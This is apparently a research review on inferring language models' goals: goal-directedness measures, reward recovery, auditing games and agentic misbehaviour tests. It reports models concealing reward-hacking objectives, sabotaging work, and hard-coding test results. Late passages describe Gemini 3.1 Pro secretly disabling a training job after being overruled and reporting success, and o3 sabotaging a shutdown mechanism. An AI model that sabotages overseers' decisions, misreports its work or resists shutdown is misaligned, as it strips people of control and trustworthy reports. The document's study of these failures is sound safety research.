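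| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite random errors and distractions | The same, and carrying out a given plan |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All of these |

Suppose there are four blocks. A random pair makes a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the best pair averages 17. A model that measures well enough to average 16.8 but actually averages 16.2 would score (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

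Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, coming close to 1 on planning and execution but seeming to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Most models fell clearly short on at least some tasks, usually because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway.

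The shortfall did not simply reflect overall skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Long conversations were not the main cause either, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in one conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

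A forecaster who knew only how well these models performed each step would therefore have overestimated their performance. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so a model's score on one task is some evidence of its effort on another. The scores measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that takes too few measurements might be pursuing that goal quite consistently.

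### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such competing influences in a simpler setting. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. All of its steps were optimal in grids without inner walls, but only 67 per cent were optimal in the most maze-like grids.

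They then rotated, mirrored and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure of performance, so GPT-OSS-20B seems to have been heading for the goal square itself. The CoinRun agent, which had apparently learned to go right, would probably have failed in a mirrored level.

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to collect a key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Some wrong moves would head towards the key by chance, so the 75 per cent figure overstates the attraction. But in a third set of grids, with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the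 model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't always override this association.

This is a small example of outcome-level prediction working better than action-level prediction. In the grids with the useless key and no door, the model reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, so a prediction that it would get there would almost always have been right. Adding that it would ignore the key would have made the prediction wrong in about one run in six. The model's attraction to the key did little harm because a detour added only a few steps. If picking up the key had set off an alarm, someone who knew only the goal in the prompt could not have ruled out the alarm going off.

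### The map inside the model

An agent that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be wrong about where things are. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to recover information from the model's internal activity. Their best probe recovered the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

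They then worked out the best moves on this recovered map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the recovered map. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be coincidences, though, because more than one of the four possible moves is often optimal. Overall, the real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better than the single most likely recovered map did, but the recovered maps did better once the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal.

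The probes also found traces of plans. Just before the model acted, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using activity from before the model started reasoning, a probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues edited the model's internal activity to change the represented position of the agent or the goal, but its choices changed only when they edited all layers at once. The recovered map is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the model's mistakes.

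### From beliefs to actions

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined how closely a model's actions follow from its beliefs. The September study, by Smolin and Wilder, covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. A single belief inferred for each case predicted the strong models' answers better than the weak models' answers.

The study also gave each model the same decision in three forms: as a probability threshold for acting, as a statement of how much worse one kind of error was than the other, and as a bet. The three forms should lead to the same choice, but weaker models often needed to be surer before acting when the decision was a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

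However, a model's beliefs can differ from one conversation to another. Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A forecaster may therefore need to know a particular copy's earlier reasoning, as well as which model it is, to predict what it will do late in a long task.

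*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much looser connection. The study again used GPT-OSS-20B and a grid with a key and a door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. Probes estimated where the model believed it was, and inverse reinforcement learning inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. The inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of its moves in a held-out test, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The same method recovered a perfect planner's choices substantially better, so the model's choices were probably less regular.

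The belief–action gap in the title is the difference in value between the best choice, given the model's estimated beliefs and values, and the choice it makes. The average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model choose immediately and 0.27 when they let it reason first. Yet after reasoning, the model's position was harder to read from its internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues also found. The two teams share four members and used the same model, so this is not an independent replication. Still, it suggests that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its apparent values without giving it a clearer picture of the grid.

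Correct beliefs did not guarantee good actions. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, all six of its reports about its situation stayed correct.

The text of the reasoning had much more influence. When the researchers replaced the start of the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and its original move only 13 to 17 per cent.

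The two studies are compatible. Smolin and Wilder asked models for single answers, often stating the aim, and found that beliefs explained strong models best. Okcu and colleagues studied one small model making a series of moves in one grid layout, so their results can't show whether stronger models have a smaller gap. They also predicted individual moves, which is harder than predicting whether the model will reach the goal.

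### Preferences without a task

If a model had stable preferences about the world, a forecaster might be able to use them when the prompt leaves the model free to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

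They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by one unit and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

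Larger models fitted this description better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If preferences were random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. These models also valued gambles at roughly the average utility of their possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

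The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

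*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that models have a single ranking and depart from it only through random noise. It finds patterns in the inconsistencies that noise doesn't explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stay the same. A single ranking could still predict choices with 94 per cent accuracy despite these patterns. For example, a model might rank most outcomes by how much they help people, but use another standard whenever both options concern animals. One ranking would then predict most of its choices and fail systematically on the rest. To predict a choice in a new situation, a forecaster would have to know which standard the model would use.

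Models can also be inconsistent when they judge what somebody else wants, as an AI shopping assistant might. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items and how much the person would pay to swap one for another. No single utility function could reproduce the answers faithfully. These judgements are about a person, so they don't show that a model's own preferences are incoherent, but an assistant that acts on them may be hard to predict from any one set of answers.

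Forecasting depends most on whether the preferences affect behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between utility and behaviour. The painting question is some evidence that preferences carry over, but the model was only answering a question about what it would choose. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated that GPT-4o's utilities implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A forecast that GPT-4o would act that way would need evidence from decisions with consequences.

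### Systematic and erratic failures

A model may fail at a task because it consistently does the wrong thing, or because it does something different each time. Only the first kind of failure could come from a coherent misaligned goal, an unintended goal that a model pursues consistently across many kinds of interaction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each kind there is. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

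error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and near 1 if its answers are right on average but scatter widely.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

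The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the results were noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

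Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports this only in part, because it can rise when a model improves. If a model's code passes a single test with probability p, the total error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, equals p. When a model improves from never passing to passing half the time, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 0 to 0.5. This may explain some of the trend with model size on hard questions, but it less easily explains the comparison of long and short attempts, where accuracy was similar.

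A model with a fixed goal can also make varied errors. If its goal is to fail a multiple-choice test and it picks one of the three wrong answers at random each time, one third of its squared error counts as variance, though its goal never changes. A driver who takes a different route to the airport every day would look even more erratic to someone who compared only the turns.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that their tasks had clear right answers and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore weak evidence against misaligned goals that come from badly chosen rewards.

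These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found that coherence grows with size. Their study covered brief choices between two options, while these findings concern mistakes in tasks that often took much longer. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail to pursue them consistently over hundreds of steps. Error-incoherence also measures a share of the error, so it can rise while the amount of incoherent error falls. If a model's error falls from 40 to 10 per cent while the incoherent share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the incoherent error falls from 20 to 8 per cent. The model's successes are then easier to predict, although its remaining failures are harder to explain by any goal.

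Averaging repeated answers can also reduce erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

### How much depends on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective, partly because behavioural measures are too permissive. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random behaves just like one looking for it. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is perfect for reaching the black hole.

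MEG gives a score of 0 in both cases, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard know of this proof, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. This seems to confuse a lack of evidence with a high score, because MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness in a system's behaviour, and a mouse's behaviour gives no such evidence when its choices make no difference.

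Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. Each description fits, just as B and C both fitted the walk along the line. An experimenter can tell some of these apart, for instance by replacing the cheese with something else yellow, but there will always be a finer distinction left to test. But as with the two diners, a forecaster only needs to make the distinctions that would change the prediction.

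Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well the observer's way of modelling a system fits it, not the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this, since their scores depend on which variables the observer chooses and in which situations they observe the system. But the observer's choices don't determine whether the predictions come true. Once someone has chosen to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B reaches the goal square, we can check the forecast against the model's runs.

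The objection is stronger when several agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the other has to guess why. Modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other quickly becomes too complex to compute. The experiments with blocks and grids avoided this problem by giving each model its own environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. Different networks can evidently do the same task in different ways. Arghal and colleagues recovered the approximate position of a network's goal from its activity, but their problem was easier because they studied a single network whose task they already knew. Their result doesn't show that a probe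 could find a goal nobody had thought of.

Rajcic and Søgaard instead propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. This avoids arguments about what counts as having a goal, such as wanting cheese, though they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings. But behavior in simulations, like any track record, may not predict behavior in new conditions, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the ways people use AI agents keep changing.

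## Can the objective a language model was trained on be recovered?

Researchers can check an inferred goal against the right answer if they chose the goal themselves. Several groups have therefore trained language models on a known objective and then tried to recover it from the models' behaviour.

Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat models. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the experiments, researchers often replace the human judges with an automatic classifier, so they know exactly which reward they used.

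### A reward for harmless text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. They then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model well above toxic outputs from the same model before training. This method, maximum-margin IRL, resembles Ng and Russell's preference for rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. The reward function was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text.

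On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84 per cent correctly, and the one from the larger model 89 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the test set's labels, not with the training reward. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the training reward, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The researchers also made the problem easier by contrasting toxic outputs with non-toxic ones. An auditor who didn't know the training was about toxicity would not know to sort the outputs that way.

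Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the original models using the recovered rewards. The smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the true reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent under the true reward. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because even the true reward had hardly changed that model.

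The fitting produced a candidate reward after each of 60 passes. Eight of the smaller model's candidates separated toxic from non-toxic sentences about equally well but gave them quite different scores. Some mainly punished toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. These differences can matter once a model acts on the reward. Suppose an answer has a 5 per cent chance of being toxic, and saying nothing scores 0. If harmless text scores 1 and toxic text scores −100, the answer's expected score is −4.05, so the model should stay silent. If the scores are instead 10 and −1, the expected score is 9.45, so the model should answer.

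Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because the candidates may reflect different human preferences and a developer can choose among them. But a single classifier supplied the reward in this experiment, so the variety doesn't reveal anything about differences between people. It shows how much about the reward the outputs left undetermined.

### An audit in five rounds

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tracks this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did for simpler agents. The method has five steps.

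1. Take a baseline model and train a copy of it with a known reward, such as a low toxicity score.
2. Give both models the same prompts and collect a short completion from each, about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. Call the trained model's completion o⁺ and the baseline's o⁻.
3. Turn each completion into a list of features φ(o), by averaging the model's internal representations of its tokens. The reward is the weighted sum R(o) = θ·φ(o), and the auditor has to find the weights θ.
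4. Treat each pair as a choice of o⁺ over o⁻, with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])).

5. Start with a prior in which every weight is probably close to zero, and update it on the pairs. Do this in five rounds with a fifth of the data each, using the posterior from one round as the prior for the next.

The Bradley–Terry formula is the Boltzmann formula for two options, so with α = 1 a reward gap of 2 again gives 88 per cent. The method treats the change that training made as if it were a series of choices, although neither model compared the two completions.

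Bou and colleagues tested how often the recovered reward ranked the trained model's completion above the baseline's. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. For models trained to be less toxic, the recovered reward did so 75 per cent of the time with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent with 8 billion. For helpfulness, which is harder to define, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent, so the eightfold increase in size made almost no difference. Even the true reward would probably score below 100 per cent, because a trained model's completion isn't always better.

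The posterior became much narrower over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the method reduces the ambiguity. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five parts, so any benefit of the rounds must come from extra data or from the approximation used to compute the posterior. Five rounds of fitting gave a much narrower posterior over rewards than a single round, but pairwise accuracy was about the same, at 0.752 against 0.760. A posterior can also become narrow around a wrong answer, as happened to the observer who didn't know that the agent had its map upside down.

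The method also gives a warning when it is unsure of a reward. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a completion's reward and the completion's distance from the training data. This sounds like strong evidence that the warnings work, but much of it follows from the form of the model. Because the approximation treats the weights as independent, the variance of the reward is

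Var[R(o)] = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …,

where σ₁² is the variance of the first weight, and so on. The researchers scaled each feature to have an average of zero in the training data. A completion with unusual features therefore gets a high variance automatically, whether or not the inferred reward is right. The warning can flag unfamiliar text, but it can't reveal that the reward is wrong about familiar text.

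Reward uncertainty was still useful in one test, where the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. A randomly chosen completion from a prompt with the keywords had a more uncertain reward than one from a prompt without them 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The toxicity classifier's score separated the two groups barely better than chance.

Finally, Bou and colleagues trained the baseline model on the recovered reward. With the first-round estimate, it produced non-toxic but useless fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. With estimates from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell by about as much as it had under the true reward. A reward that ranks existing outputs fairly well can therefore be badly wrong about new ones, and training a model on it will tend to produce the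 outputs it scores wrongly.

### What short completions leave open

These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the reward was always a weighted sum of fixed features. The auditor also needed the baseline model, because the method compares its completions with those of the trained model. The method therefore infers only what the training changed. An unwanted aim that both models share, perhaps acquired from the text they first learned from, affects both completions and may not appear in the recovered reward.

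The largest gap concerns AI agents that work for hours. Bou and colleagues treat each completion as a single decision with no later consequences. This is reasonable for 20 tokens, but an agent's actions change what it can do next. Suppose an agent deletes a log file. It may value the deletion itself, need the disk space for its task, or wrongly believe that the file is a copy. A reward for the text of the command would be high in all three cases, but we would predict different behavior across them when the disk has plenty of space.

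To separate them, an auditor would need a model of where the agent's actions lead and what the agent believes about those actions. The auditor would also have to divide the credit for a good result among hundreds of steps, where potential shaping and the discount factor matter. The approach may still work for agents, but good results on short completions are not evidence that it does.

### Finding the features behind reward hacking

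Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a recovered reward to look for reward hacking. Their starting point is a formula for ideal RLHF, in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the baseline model:

P_trained(answer) = P_baseline(answer) × exp(R/β) / Z.

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. If training makes one answer three times as likely and another half as likely, the first answer's reward must be higher than the second's by β ln 6, or about 1.8β. This comparison works only between answers to the same prompt, because Z differs from prompt to prompt.

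Beigi and colleagues trained a separate network to score one answer from the trained model above four from the baseline, instead of calculating these probabilities directly. The network's scores served as the recovered reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When the researchers trained the baseline on the recovered reward, GPT-4 chose the resulting model's answers over those of the original trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no overall preference.

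That result shows that the recovered reward can reproduce the behaviour, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs without a separate reward, did slightly better. In one comparison, DPO achieved 49.6 per cent against 48.1 for the recovered reward. Reproducing a model's behaviour therefore doesn't require an explicit account of its objective. The advantage of a separate reward is that an auditor can examine its components.

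The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. This let them express the total reward as a sum of contributions from individual features. They then collected answers already known to be reward hacking and flagged each feature that raised the reward of these answers and contributed at least two standard deviations more than usual. For example, a feature for restating the question that normally adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, would be flagged if it added 0.25 in the hacked answers, which is three standard deviations above normal.

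For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features related to elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19. Penalising the flagged features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23 to 8 per cent, while the model still refused about nine in ten harmful ones.

The method requires 100 to 500 examples of the hacking in question, so it is better at explaining a problem someone already suspects than at discovering new ones. Beigi and colleagues look for a reward that explains how the model's behaviour changed, and they don't claim it is the exact reward used in training. The features they find belong to their own scoring network, which may represent things differently from the language model.

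### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective or behaviour into a model, and others try to find it. An inverse planner needs a list of candidate goals, but the auditors start without one. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

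People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, therefore tested an AI investigator on Marks and colleagues' model. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both important for finding the goal. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so the success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

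Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

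| Investigator's tools | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many raw-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many answers that the model must continue from a given start | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from a separate automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and changes to the model's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

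In the three most successful versions, another model wrote the varied prompts for the investigator. On average, tools that used the model's internal activity helped with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but they lowered the success rate when that training was stronger.

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool revealed features about the input and output of programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

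The scoring was fairly generous. The investigator made ten guesses after each investigation, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them captured the planted behaviour. If each guess independently had a 5 per cent chance of matching by luck, at least one of the ten would match about 40 per cent of the time. *Distill to Detect* (2026) applied a stricter rule to the same kind of investigator, requiring its final report to name the concrete preference, such as a liking for owls. However, that investigator started with the information that it was looking for some kind of preference.

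The investigator's success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51 per cent of the time with the easiest type of model and 22 per cent with the hardest. An audit that finds nothing may therefore be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a harmful behaviour, and the audit would find it 22 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 8 per cent.

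### Catching a saboteur

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe what is probably the game closest to a real safety check. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but not to evade an audit. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two harmless ones. A human auditor had two hours to estimate the probability that each model was a saboteur.

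The auditor put all three saboteurs above 97 per cent and both harmless models below 50 per cent. Tossing a coin for each model would classify all five correctly one time in 32. Without the human, the automated agent's summary and average scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but many milder oddities obscured them when it combined the results. The auditor also knew what kind of problem to look for, which makes this easier than discovering an unspecified goal.

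The games may also be easier or harder than auditing an ordinary model, because planting a behaviour can damage the model in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models from two earlier sets of games. ("Model organism" means a model deliberately given a known flaw.) Some had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation but still showed the planted behaviour. Across 19 of the re-examined models, one tool for reading internal activity showed the planted behaviour more clearly in those that had kept more general knowledge. Success rates in auditing games therefore depend partly on how the researchers built the models, and it is unclear whether this makes them too high or too low as estimates for an ordinary model.

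Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a way to test for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They train the model briefly on examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in a hidden form begins to show it more readily than one that doesn't.

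The test worked on seven of Sheshadri and colleagues' models and on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When the researchers let only 5 per cent of the parameters change, its level of false claims reached 64 per cent of the level with no restriction. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. An auditor still has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test gives a wrong answer.

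### The training objective and the model's own goal

Even perfect recovery of the training reward would not show what the model pursues, because training can lead to goal misgeneralisation, which *AI Deception* (2025) discusses as the inner alignment problem. Suppose two auditors studied the CoinRun agent on its training levels, and one reported "get the coin" while the other reported "go right". The first auditor's answer would match the training reward, but the second auditor would correctly predict what the agent does when the coin moves. A forecaster should therefore judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations. Most of the reward-recovery experiments do not score it this way.

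The training reward can also differ from what the developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. An auditor who inferred that such a system's objective was to convince evaluators would have recovered what training rewarded. The auditor would still not know whether the system pursued that objective in conversations that nobody was evaluating.

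An auditor can distinguish a training objective from a model's own goal only in situations where the two lead to different behaviour. A model trained with a toxicity classifier might avoid hurting people, avoid swear words, or avoid heated subjects. All three habits would lower its toxicity score on most prompts. But if a lawyer asks it to copy out a witness statement that contains swearing, only the habit of avoiding swear words clearly predicts that it will alter the text. Only the habit of avoiding hurting people clearly predicts that it will refuse to write a cruel remark in polite language. The auditor should write down each prediction before seeing the model's answers, because it is easy to find a goal that fits them afterwards.

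If the model is an agent, the auditor can also change what its actions achieve. Suppose developers rewarded a coding agent whenever its program passed the tests. The agent might aim to write working software or to pass the tests. The auditor can distinguish these aims by including a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The result is harder to interpret if the agent cares about reward itself, because it will do whatever it thinks the grader will reward in that situation.

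Evidence from inside the model could also help. Suppose researchers edited the model's representation of a goal, and the model then pursued a different result by whatever steps were needed. That would be stronger evidence than a reward fitted to its outputs. Arghal and colleagues tried edits of this kind, with only limited success.

Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models show how a planted objective can change as a model learns it. One of the three had learned sabotage only from coding work at Anthropic, yet it also gave worse answers to general questions about Anthropic's work, which fits the goal of harming the company. But the saboteurs also did some damage in outside users' coding sessions that had the same format as the training data, which that goal doesn't predict. They sabotaged less on a different set of coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Their behaviour evidently depended on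 the format of the task as well as on whose work it was, and the researchers could detect this only because they had tested the models on work unrelated to Anthropic.

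## What can be concluded about an agent's motives when it misbehaves in a test?

When an ordinary model misbehaves in a test, the testers can see what it did, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote beforehand, but they need to know why it acted that way to predict what it will do elsewhere. If it deleted a file because it misread an instruction, clearer instructions may be enough, but if it was hiding something, it may find another way to hide it. The testers have no known answer to check their explanation against, unlike in an auditing game, where the researchers who planted the goal know what the auditors should find.

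### From an episode to a motive

In a typical test, researchers invent a situation, such as a company whose emails the model can read and answer, and give the model a task and some tools. They run the test many times because the model's actions vary. Another language model sorts the runs into categories such as "complied" and "sabotaged", which gives a rate of misbehaviour. To infer a motive, the researchers read the model's reasoning and change details of the situation to see whether the rate changes.

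*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes interference by Gemini 3.1 Pro that looks deliberate. Gemini acted as a research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. According to the project's messages, Gemini had objected and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. It then made the training program load a file of zeros instead of the real data, so the procedure had no effect, and reported a successful run. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Only one of the eleven other models interfered covertly, and it did so once.

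Gemini's reasoning suggests that it probably didn't make a simple mistake, but it may have been playing the part of a dissenting colleague, because the scenario supplied its earlier objections. Lynch and colleagues also found the scenario by searching for failures, partly with Gemini 3.1 Pro itself.

When an agent misbehaves, for example by disabling a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task, several motives can usually explain the action, and they can operate together.

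| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The agent has a lasting goal of staying in operation | It will also resist after finishing the task |
| It is eager to finish the task | It will accept shutdown once the task is done |
| The instructions were ambiguous | It will accept shutdown if told which instruction comes first |
| It is playing a role or solving what it takes to be a puzzle | It will behave differently when nothing suggests a story or a puzzle |
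| It is trying to please whoever grades it | It will accept shutdown if it believes the grader rewards that |
| It made a mistake | It will stop once it understands what the script does |

### The shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported a similar test. Partway through a series of maths problems, models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown.

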